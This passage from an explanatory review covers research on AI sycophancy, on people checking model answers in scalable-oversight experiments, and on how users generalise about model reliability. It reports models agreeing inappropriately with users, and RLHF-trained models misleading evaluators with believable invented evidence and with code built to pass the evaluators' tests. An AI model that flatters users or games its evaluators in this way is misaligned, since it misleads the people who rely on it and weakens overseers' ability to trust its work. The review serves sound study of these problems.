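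Following such a request is not always a fault, since a debater may want arguments for only one side. But these prompts also asked whether the claim was true, and the instructions shifted answers even on settled facts. For example, a model could defend answering "no" when asked whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees by citing geometry on curved surfaces. Everyday questions such as the one about remote work fall between stating an opinion and requesting support. A yes-or-no test also misses answers that are accurate but selective, and it was one-sided facts that changed attitudes in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

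Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied the last step of the loop with a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task. This time the rule was "three even numbers", and a chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied the triples. In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple, guessed the rule and said how likely they were to be right, from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 557 people to chatbots that chose the next triple in different ways:

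| How the chatbot chose triples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number triples | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Told to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Told to confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot, with no special instructions, had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Wason's students had chosen their own uninformative tests, but here the chatbot chose them. In another group, whose chatbot was instructed to praise them, 11.8% found the rule, so the ordinary chatbot held people back even without extra flattery.

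A participant can be misled in this way even if she reasons correctly from what she sees. Suppose she thinks that "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely rules, and that a tenth of all even-number triples go up by two. She also assumes that the chatbot picks at random from the triples that fit the true rule. Each triple that goes up by two is then ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one, so after she sees two of them, the odds are 100 to one (10 × 10) in favor of the narrow rule.

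If the chatbot is instead choosing triples to match her guess, she will see triples that go up by two whichever rule is true. The likelihood ratio is then one, so her odds should not change. She does the arithmetic correctly but from a wrong assumption about how the chatbot chooses triples.

Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this result. In their model, many ideal reasoners each name a rule, with more probable rules named more often, and then receive examples drawn from the rule they named. The group's average probability for each rule does not change, although individual members grow more certain. The loop can therefore occur without confirmation bias in the user, and a user who has the bias will probably make it worse.

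A model's agreement can also affect a user's opinion of the model. Batista and Griffiths observe that a chatbot is likely to answer yes whether someone asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. A person who asks only one of these questions will hear her impression confirmed and may think the chatbot knows about films.

Wason's puzzle is abstract, and nobody has much at stake in it. When people face practical choices, sycophantic advice does not always harden their opinions. In an experiment reported by Human Progress, 1,500 people made decisions in 30 settings with advice from a model that favoured their initial leanings and flattered them. On average, the advice moved them away from those leanings, contrary to what most of the experts surveyed had predicted. Perhaps even a slanted answer includes points the user had not considered.

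### What happens when models train on these preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust a language model to get high scores from a *preference model*, a second model trained to predict which answers people choose. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the preference model can learn to give those answers higher scores.

Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. For 95% of the misconceptions in their test, it scored a convincing sycophantic reply above a correction without an explanation. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

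Optimizing against the preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to what users said they liked and repeated their mistakes more often. But some forms of sycophancy decreased when the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so human preferences cannot be the only cause.

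In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined the related danger that training on human approval could make wrong answers more convincing. They trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and Deepseek-Coder 7B to write code. Rewards for the story answers came either from a preference model based on Chatbot Arena votes or from one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. The researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because they had found that people mostly check code with a few simple ones.

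The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each program. They earned more when they judged correctly. Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts considerably:

| Task and source of the scores | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
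|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the story model gave more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent at least as long on the models' work after training as before, so they had not become lazier.

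However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* raises serious doubts about the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and describe several problems. The training program cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions no longer had an answer in the text. The preference model was not given the story at all. A model trained this way can still learn to argue well even though it can hardly learn to answer correctly.

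The three critics repeated the training for the version based on Arena votes. They gave both models the full stories, used the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full text.

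Wen and colleagues told the critics that the preference models' limited information was intentional, because real evaluators also lack information. Their measurements still show that people can accept more wrong answers after a model has been trained for approval. But the measurements are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in ordinary training, where the preference model can often distinguish good answers from bad ones. The critics found that about a third of the programming model's problem descriptions were also missing their endings, but they did not retrain that model or repeat the human evaluations.

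They accept the broader concern and note that optimising for users' feedback has already caused such problems in products. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

A language model used as the rater may still reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid awkward corrections "even when the user is factually wrong", although the request did not mention sycophancy.

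The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with grades based on 20 such qualities or on their opposites. The copies graded on the qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those graded on the opposites. The gap is small, and the researchers had picked qualities likely to produce one. With 20 qualities chosen at random, the effects went in both directions.

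### How sycophantic are current models?

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Such high rates are no longer typical of models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, 3,298 messages written to tempt them into agreeing. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. These rates help compare models, but they don't show how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary conversations.

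How often a model agrees inappropriately can also vary with the user. On average, the 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages whose writers seemed open to it. Models may therefore be least likely to correct the people who most need it.

Many chatbots now keep notes about their users. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph description of a fictional user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, an older model. A description of somebody else had little effect. Penn State reports a study of 38 people's real conversations over two weeks, which also found that stored information about a user can make a chatbot more likely to agree.

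Comparing two chatbots by asking them the same question can mislead a user if one has months of notes about her and the other has none. The one with notes may seem wiser partly because it is better at guessing what she already thinks.

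## Does seeing the model's answer bias the person who checks it?

People who check a model's work usually read its answer first, so they start with an opinion they didn't form themselves. Automation bias could make them accept the answer too easily, and confirmation bias could affect how they read any evidence they find. But if the model is usually right, trusting it is sensible, so an experiment on this problem needs a standard for how much trust the answer deserves.

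The problem is especially important in research on *scalable oversight*, which looks for ways people can supervise models that know more than they do. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, report two experiments in which people judged a model's answers on subjects most of them knew little about. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

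### Checking an answer by questioning the model

In Study 1, the researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated on their own how likely each answer was to be right. They then questioned GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, without using other sources, and gave a new estimate. The researchers had tested the model on every question beforehand, and they gave each participant three questions it had answered correctly and one it had answered wrongly.

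Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying its answer every time. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, but their overall score of 71% implies that they missed about 103 of the 576 cases where it was right.

Not all 72 of those successes came from participants spotting an error. In 20 cases, GPT-3.5 had given the wrong answer before the conversation but gave the right one during it. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, or both.

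Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 earlier experiments that found a similar pattern. When the AI was better at a task than the person, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone, but when the person was better, they did better together than either did alone.

### How much trust does the answer deserve?

Accuracy only records which answer a participant preferred in the end. To measure how far beliefs moved, the researchers used *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is a probability. On average, participants moved towards the model's answer by 1.51 when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who initially gave the model's answer a 50% probability (log-odds of 0) would end at 82% after the larger shift and 69% after the smaller one.

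Bayes' rule often requires a person to move towards the model's answer even when it is wrong, so this shift can look like a bias without being one. Suppose a participant can't tell which of two answers is right, but knows that the model gets 75% of such questions right. The odds that its answer is correct are three to one (0.75/0.25), so she should move from 50% to 75%, a shift of ln 3, or 1.10, in log-odds. She can't tell which of the model's answers are wrong, so she should give those 75% as well. If she had started at 60% for the other answer, the same shift should take her to 67% for the model's.

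By this benchmark, participants in Study 1 did not trust wrong answers too much, since they moved towards them by 0.80 rather than 1.10. They moved further towards right answers than wrong ones, so they had got some useful information from the conversations.

Participants may still have been too confident overall. Their final probability for the model's answer, averaged in log-odds, was 81%, while the model was right 75% of the time. This gap doesn't prove overconfidence, because averaging log-odds gives extra weight to people who were almost certain. Participants also had to guess how reliable the model was, because they had heard only that it was usually right.

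The more accurate a model is, the stronger the evidence a checker should need before overruling it, and this threshold rises steeply. If a model is right 95% of the time, the odds in favour of its answer are 19 to one, so a checker with no other knowledge needs evidence stronger than 19 to one to prefer the alternative. For GPT-3.5 on these questions, three to one was enough. Current models answer many more such questions correctly, so a level of trust that was excessive in 2023 could now be too low. The remaining errors are also harder to catch, because a checker needs much better evidence to justify overruling the model.

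### Do arguments for both answers help?

Psychologists have long found that people judge more fairly when they have to consider the opposite of what they believe. In Study 1, the researchers therefore showed half the participants two arguments written by GPT-3.5, one for each answer, before the conversation.

| Measure | Without the arguments | With the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
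| Average shift towards the model's answer, in log-odds | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

The planned tests found no significant overall benefit, either in accuracy or in the probability participants gave to the right answer. The arguments did make participants less inclined to follow the model. An unplanned analysis found that those who had read the arguments were more often right when the model was wrong, but each participant saw only one wrong answer, so this result needs a larger test.

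The *Brier score* is based on the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily but also penalises needless doubt. People who had read both arguments had worse scores. They were less sure of the model's answers, three-quarters of which were right. The same doubt might have improved their scores if the model had been wrong more often. An intervention that makes people more sceptical can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on how many wrong answers the experimenter includes.

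### Twenty minutes of research

People in Study 1 could check the model only by talking to it. For Study 2, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers and let them search the web. Each freelancer answered 48 questions over several weeks, at $17.50 a question, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban translation. They gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's step-by-step answer, and gave their probabilities again. They then researched the question for about 20 minutes without AI and gave a final rating. GPT-4 had answered 36 of the 48 questions (75%) correctly.

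For each problem, half the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The questions didn't improve final accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Experts who reviewed the questions for the 12 wrong answers thought that only 39% would point a non-expert in a useful direction. People who received the questions gained less confidence in GPT-4's right answers than the other group did, but just as much in its wrong ones.

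The 12 wrong answers also provided the main evidence of bias. Participants became more confident in these answers after reading them, and more confident still after doing their own research. This happened in both groups, including among the last 39 participants, who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

The increase on reading an answer is what Bayes' rule recommends, but the increase after research is harder to defend. Suppose a researcher is 75% sure of the model's answer, and that a web search turns up support for 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Bayes' rule then gives the following:

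| Result of the search | Her new probability | How often this happens if the answer is right | How often this happens if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finds support | 83% | 80% | 50% |
| She finds none | 55% | 20% | 50% |

If the answer is wrong, the checker ends up 83% confident in it half the time and 55% confident the other half, an average of 69%. If it is right, her average is 77%. Her confidence in a particular wrong answer may well rise, but her average confidence across many wrong answers should fall below the 75% she started with. The same holds for any other figures in the example, provided that she knows how reliable her searches are. If her searches are uninformative, she should stay at 75%.

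### How far did people go beyond the benchmark?

The researchers' published averages allow a rough estimate of how much confidence in wrong answers rose. In the group without suggested research questions, the log-odds of the right answer rose by 1.17 between the first rating and the last. The shift towards GPT-4's answer was 0.72 larger when it was right than when it was wrong. Call the shift towards wrong answers *w*. A move towards a wrong answer is a move away from the right one, so it counts as negative:

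0.75 × (*w* + 0.72) − 0.25 × *w* = 1.17

This gives a *w* of about 1.26. The same calculation for the other group gives almost the same figure. About 0.77 of the rise of 1.17 came during the research, which leaves 0.40 for reading GPT-4's answer. If reading moved people equally towards right and wrong answers, it moved them by 0.80 each time, because 0.75 × 0.80 − 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.40. For someone who began at 50%, the estimates are:

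| Stage | Confidence in GPT-4's answer when it was right | Confidence when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After reading the answer | 69% | 69% |
| After the research | 88% | 78% |
| Benchmark for trusting GPT-4 without doing research | 75% | 75% |

On these figures, people trusted the answer slightly too little when they first read it, so part of the later increase may have been a delayed correction. Their final confidence in wrong answers was only three points above the benchmark, which is too small a difference to rely on in an estimate like this. The effect of the research is stronger evidence of a problem. Twenty minutes of it should have pushed their confidence in wrong answers well below 75%, but they were still about as sure of these answers as someone who had trusted GPT-4 and done no research.

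Participants' explanations suggest two reasons. One wrote of a wrong answer, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided", because AI was usually right. This is close to the benchmark and isn't a bias. Others became more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted GPT-4. Finding no contradiction is good evidence only if a search would normally expose a wrong answer. A person with no legal training who spends 20 minutes on the rules of evidence may find no contradiction whether the answer is right or wrong. In that case the likelihood ratio is about one, so her confidence shouldn't change.

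Recchia and colleagues also suspect that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they confirmed a claim leading up to it. For example, a wrong legal answer can state several rules correctly and then misapply one. Someone who looks up the rules will find that almost everything in the answer is true.

### Would the questions have misled anyone?

Another possible explanation doesn't involve bias. GPT-4 learned largely from text on the internet, and it may have failed on these 12 questions because much of what is online points to the wrong answer. If so, an open-minded researcher who had never seen GPT-4's answer could have become confident in the same wrong answer. Ruling this out would have required randomly assigning some people to research the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers.

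The researchers had ten people research all 48 questions without AI, but they recruited this group separately. Its members averaged 73%, almost the same as everyone else. With only ten people and a standard deviation of 12 points, the true average for people working without AI could plausibly be from about 64% to 82%, so seeing GPT-4's answers could have raised or lowered accuracy by several points. The researchers report only this group's overall score. If its errors were mostly on the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, the questions themselves were probably misleading. If it did well on those 12 and failed on others, seeing GPT-4's answer probably misled the main groups.

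The ten people who didn't see GPT-4's answers differed much more from one another than those who did, whose scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. Two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of them. If people mostly follow a model that is right 75% of the time, both strong and weak researchers will end up near 75%. An average can hide this effect because the model raises the scores of weak researchers and lowers those of strong ones.

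In the version of the paper presented at a 2026 conference, the researchers add that the bias may not appear with better oversight methods or when experts do the checking. Both experiments also used questions with only two possible answers, whereas a person judging a long report can accept some parts and reject others.

### Did people in an earlier experiment catch the model's errors?

Study 1 was partly a response to a more encouraging result from Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022). In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, they asked people to answer difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. One set of questions came from exams in many subjects, and the other was about short stories of some 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. On both sets, people with the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than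 the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

The experiment was small, with five people and 100 questions for each set. Bowman and colleagues also left out one person from each set because they had designed the experiment for people who knew less than the model. Without help, these two had done far better than the others, one scoring 84% on the exam questions and the other 89% on the stories.

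Participants said they had cross-examined the chatbot and asked it for specific facts. Recchia and colleagues checked the transcripts for signs that this had worked. On the exam questions, people who ended up right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In the original experiment, people did best on the questions where they sent no messages.

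They may therefore have followed a simpler strategy, which was to answer the questions they knew and accept the chatbot's answer to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and the chatbot gets 65% right:

| Who answers | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone, guessing when unsure | 40% + 60% × 0.25 | 55% |
| The chatbot alone | | 65% |
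| The person when she knows, otherwise the chatbot | 40% + 60% × 0.65 | 79% |

The pair beats the chatbot by 14 points, although the person never finds a flaw in its output. This advantage shrinks as models improve. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the pair would score 97%, a gain of only two points. A method that depends on people already knowing some of the answers does little to help them supervise a model that can answer nearly every question they can.

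The message counts are only weak evidence for this explanation, because people probably ask more about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong even if asking helped. The explanation also doesn't work for the stories, where participants hadn't had time to learn the answers. On the stories, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy, and people with the chatbot still beat the chatbot alone. So Bowman and colleagues' participants may well have done some real checking.

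### When a model's answer replaces "I don't know"

The experiments described so far did not let people decline to answer when they weren't sure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people who always had that option. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always invent an answer.

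In the first experiment, people in the AI group could ask the model each question directly. The later experiments used answers saved from the first, and in the last one, the AI's answer appeared automatically. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | Money at stake? | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
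|---|---|---|---|
| Live answers on request | No | 36% | 6% |
| Saved answers on request | No | 44% | 3% |
| The same, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| The same, with reminders of the payment and no confidence ratings | No | 32% | 2% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| Saved answers shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. The share of wrong answers rose from about 45% without AI to 89% with it. The AI's wrong answers must therefore have replaced some right answers that people had or would have reached, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. People with AI had an average confidence of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it.

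Most participants seem to have copied the saved answers. The researchers accepted "green", one of the three saved answers about the colour of a cartoon turtle, as correct. They may also have accepted "white" with blue trim, one of the saved answers about the football uniform. Copying every saved answer would therefore score about 6%, or 11% if the uniform answer counted. People scored 7% when the answers appeared automatically and no money was at stake.

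People were more careful when money was at stake. They asked the AI for help slightly less often and answered 14% to 17% of questions correctly, compared with 7% to 11% otherwise. But they were still much less accurate than people without AI and much less willing to say "I don't know."

### What can deliberately wrong advice tell us?

Whether participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments were sensible to trust the tool depends on what they had reason to expect from it. The researchers argue that this trust can't have been sensible reliance on a good tool, because the tool was almost always wrong. But participants didn't know that, and many had probably used better models. In July 2026, the researchers put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were frequently right on five. All three failed on the sixth, about a character's car in an Italian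 comedy.

When a right answer wins 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, answering is worthwhile for anyone who is more than 50% sure. Someone who expects the AI to be right most of the time should therefore give its answer instead of saying "I don't know". The experiments show that people rarely notice when such a model fails on a question they can't answer themselves, but not that people trust models more than the models' usual record justifies.

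They also cannot show whether access to AI makes people more or less accurate in everyday life, because that depends on how often the AI is wrong. People who copy a model every time are right as often as the model. People without AI got 27.5% of these questions right, so copying any model that was right more often than that would have made them more accurate.

This threshold is higher when mistakes have worse consequences. In the experiment with payment reminders, the payment rule implies that participants lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 cents with it. Always copying the model would beat the result without AI only if the model were right on more than about 47% of the questions. The model would have to be more accurate still if a wrong answer did much more harm than a right one did good, as with a question about a drug dose.

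Deliberately wrong advice is useful in experiments because it shows directly how people respond to errors. If an AI is right 95% of the time, an experimenter has to ask 1,000 questions to see about 50 errors, and people who follow every answer will look like excellent judges. But people may respond differently to an error from a model that has been right many times before, and Marcoccia and colleagues note that they did not test advice that is usually correct.

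Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied how often a chatbot's advice was right. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded participants 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

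Trust was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. These chatbots were arguing for an assigned answer, so they may have been more persuasive than a model that is simply wrong. Even so, the results suggest that people can learn when to distrust a model if they find out soon enough that it was wrong. A programmer may find out within seconds by running the model's code, but a mistake in advice about a will may come to light only after the person who relied on it has died.

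## What do people infer from a few successes and failures?

A user who learns that a chatbot was wrong about one film still has to decide whether to trust it about another film, or about her tax return. Her human generalization function is the rule she uses to predict, from the answers she has seen, how the chatbot will do on other tasks. It can mislead her even if she judges every answer correctly, because it determines which tasks she gives the chatbot next.

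### How a better model can do worse in use

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, compare two ways of scoring a model. A conventional test fixes the questions in advance:

score on a fixed test = Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x))

Here x is a question and f(x) is the model's answer to it. The function t equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p(x) is the question's share of the test. In ordinary use, people pick the questions, and their choice depends on what they think of the model:

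score in use = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

The only change is that h(x | f), the share of question x among the questions people give to model f, replaces p(x). On a fixed test, a model that correctly answers every question its rival does, and perhaps more, always scores at least as high as the rival, but in use it can score lower because people may give the two models different questions.

To prove that the reversal is possible, suppose the better model, A, gets at least one question wrong and the weaker model, B, gets at least one right. If people happen to give A only a question it gets wrong and B only a question it gets right, A scores 0 and B scores 1. This proof relies on users choosing questions extremely badly, so it doesn't show how often a reversal happens.

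Vafa and colleagues also give a more believable example. Two models can both do arithmetic. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Suppose a user has 60 arithmetic questions and 20 of each kind of calculus:

| | Narrow model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (60 questions) | All right | All right |
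| Multivariable calculus (20) | All wrong | All right |
| Single-variable calculus (20) | All wrong | All wrong |
| Score on all 100 questions | 60% | 80% |
| What the user gives it after a short trial | Arithmetic only | Everything |
| Score in use | 100% | 80% |

The user sees the narrow model fail at calculus and uses it only for arithmetic. She sees the broad model solve a hard calculus problem and reasonably assumes it can solve easier ones.

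Whether the user is worse off with the broad model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The broad model gives her 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, while the narrow model gives her 60 right answers and no wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful (80 − 20 = 60). The broad model is better if a wrong answer does less harm than that, and worse if it does more. The score in use doesn't account for this tradeoff because it excludes the questions she kept for herself.

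### What one answer tells people about another

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people generalize. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 sets of test problems on subjects such as law, chemistry, logic and film recommendations.

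When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimates. A right answer about a television comedy, for instance, has no obvious bearing on arithmetic. The researchers therefore collected the data in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and drew most of the next stage's pairs from those it ranked highest. The final dataset has 18,972 examples, including a test set of 492 that each combine the answers of at least eight people.

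On the test examples, BERT distinguished pairs that changed people's beliefs from pairs that didn't with an AUC of 0.81, where guessing scores 0.5. A formula that used only whether the model's first answer was right scored 0.60. People's generalizations are therefore fairly regular, and the wording of the questions helps to predict them. But the researchers picked the test pairs from the top and bottom 1% of BERT's ranking, and BERT would probably do worse on pairs in between.

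Errors changed beliefs more often than successes did. For 10,000 random pairs, the average probability of a change of belief predicted by BERT was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. People respond similarly to other kinds of automation. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did a memory task with an automated aid, and its failures changed their trust more than its successes did.

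Reacting more strongly to a model's failures than to its successes isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose a person thinks a model has an 80% chance of answering the first of two questions correctly. Under Bayes' rule, her expected estimate for the second question after seeing the first answer must equal her current estimate. So 0.8 times the rise after a success must equal 0.2 times the fall after a failure, which makes the fall four times as large as the rise. If a success would raise her estimate by two percentage points and a failure would lower it by eight, she may well not bother to report the two-point change.

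Participants also seemed to consider how easy a question was. BERT predicted that a right answer to a simple question about colours would hardly affect people's beliefs about whether the LLM could answer a difficult chemistry question, but that a wrong answer probably would. One participant explained a change in belief by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

This way of reasoning works better for people than for models. In a small follow-up with chemistry and logic questions, participants knew that some answers came from people and some from AI systems, but not which. When the answerer was a person, they usually did better on the next question if participants were more confident in them. That link was less clear for language models. The follow-up covered only these two subjects, and only 15 people supplied the human answers.

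### Do stronger models create more false confidence?

Vafa and colleagues then measured how well people's expectations would fit eight real models. For each pair of questions, they scored the expectation with this formula:

score = y·b + α·(1 − y)·(1 − b)

Let *y* be 1 if the model gets the new question right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and let *b* be a person's probability that it will be right. An expectation is scored on confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, with α as the weight on doubt. A user should rely on the model when *b* is greater than α(1 − *b*), or equivalently when *b* is above α/(1 + α). She needs to be more than 50% sure when α is 1, and more than 99% sure when α is 99, as it might be for medical advice.

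The researchers divided each score by the highest score possible for that model, so 1 would be perfect. Four of the eight models came out as follows:

| Threshold for relying on the model | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 70B | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% sure | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% sure | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% sure | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% sure | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

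GPT-4 has the best score of all eight models when mistakes matter little and the worst when they matter a great deal. This is probably because a strong model usually gets the first question right, which raises people's expectations of its other answers, including the ones it will get wrong. For example, participants became more confident about Llama-2 70B's arithmetic after it correctly calculated a quantity in economics, but it then got a line of arithmetic wrong.

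GPT-4's fall from best to worst at the 99% threshold is weak evidence because the scores are so close. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers and is roughly the average doubt people would have about them. GPT-4's 0.379 and Alpaca's 0.392 both mean that people would give a wrong answer a little over a 60% chance of being right, and the best and worst models differ by about one percentage point. Each score also comes from only 500 sampled pairs, and GPT-4's depends on fewer wrong answers because it made relatively few mistakes.

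Dividing by the highest possible score also means that a model gets no credit for making fewer mistakes. If people are equally overconfident about two models' wrong answers, the models will score nearly the same at the 99% threshold, even if one gives five times as many wrong answers and would do far more damage. The table therefore shows how well people can tell where a model fails, but it doesn't show that a cautious user in 2024 was safer with Alpaca than with GPT-4.

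Participants also never judged these eight models. The researchers used BERT to estimate what people would believe, and filled in average beliefs where it predicted a change. The calculation accounts for whether a model got the first question right, but not for its name, its style or anything users had heard about it. All eight models are now several generations old.

### Human difficulty as a guide to AI difficulty

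The calculus example works because the broad model's abilities don't follow the order in which people learn mathematics. Researchers call this unevenness *jaggedness*, or the *jagged frontier*. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes current leading models as reaching expert level on many hard tasks while failing at others that most people find simple. The term makes sense only in relation to people, since a model's profile looks jagged when tasks are ordered by how hard humans find them.

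Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge AI by how hard tasks are for humans, a habit they call human projection. They give the example of ChatGPT, which passed an MBA exam but could not count the letter "r" in "strawberry". A person who could not count letters would almost certainly fail the exam too.

Their theory starts with an *ability model*, a simplified picture of how people assess one another. In this model, each person has a single level of ability in a subject, and each task has a level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Succeeding at a hard task is therefore stronger evidence of high ability than succeeding at an easy one, and failing at an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing at a hard one. Exam boards use similar models to grade standardized tests.

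For example, suppose a strong student solves 98% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 20%. A teacher who thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak would expect a 45% chance of success on a hard problem. After seeing one result, Bayes' rule gives her these figures:

| What the teacher sees | Probability that the student is strong | Expected success on another hard problem |
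|---|---|---|
| Success on a hard problem | 78% | 59% |
| Success on an easy problem | 55% | 48% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 27% | 34% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 9% | 25% |

Human projection means applying this reasoning to an AI with the wrong difficulties. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives as

perceived difficulty = λ · (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) · (difficulty for the AI)

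where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. In their account, people who know less about what the AI finds hard lean more on what humans find hard. They therefore decline to call projection an error in itself. For someone who knows almost nothing about a model, comparing it to a person may be the best available guess. The damage depends on how far the model's difficulties differ from ours.

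To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test. They measured difficulty by the share of online participants who got each problem wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the participants. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so how hard people found a problem did not help predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

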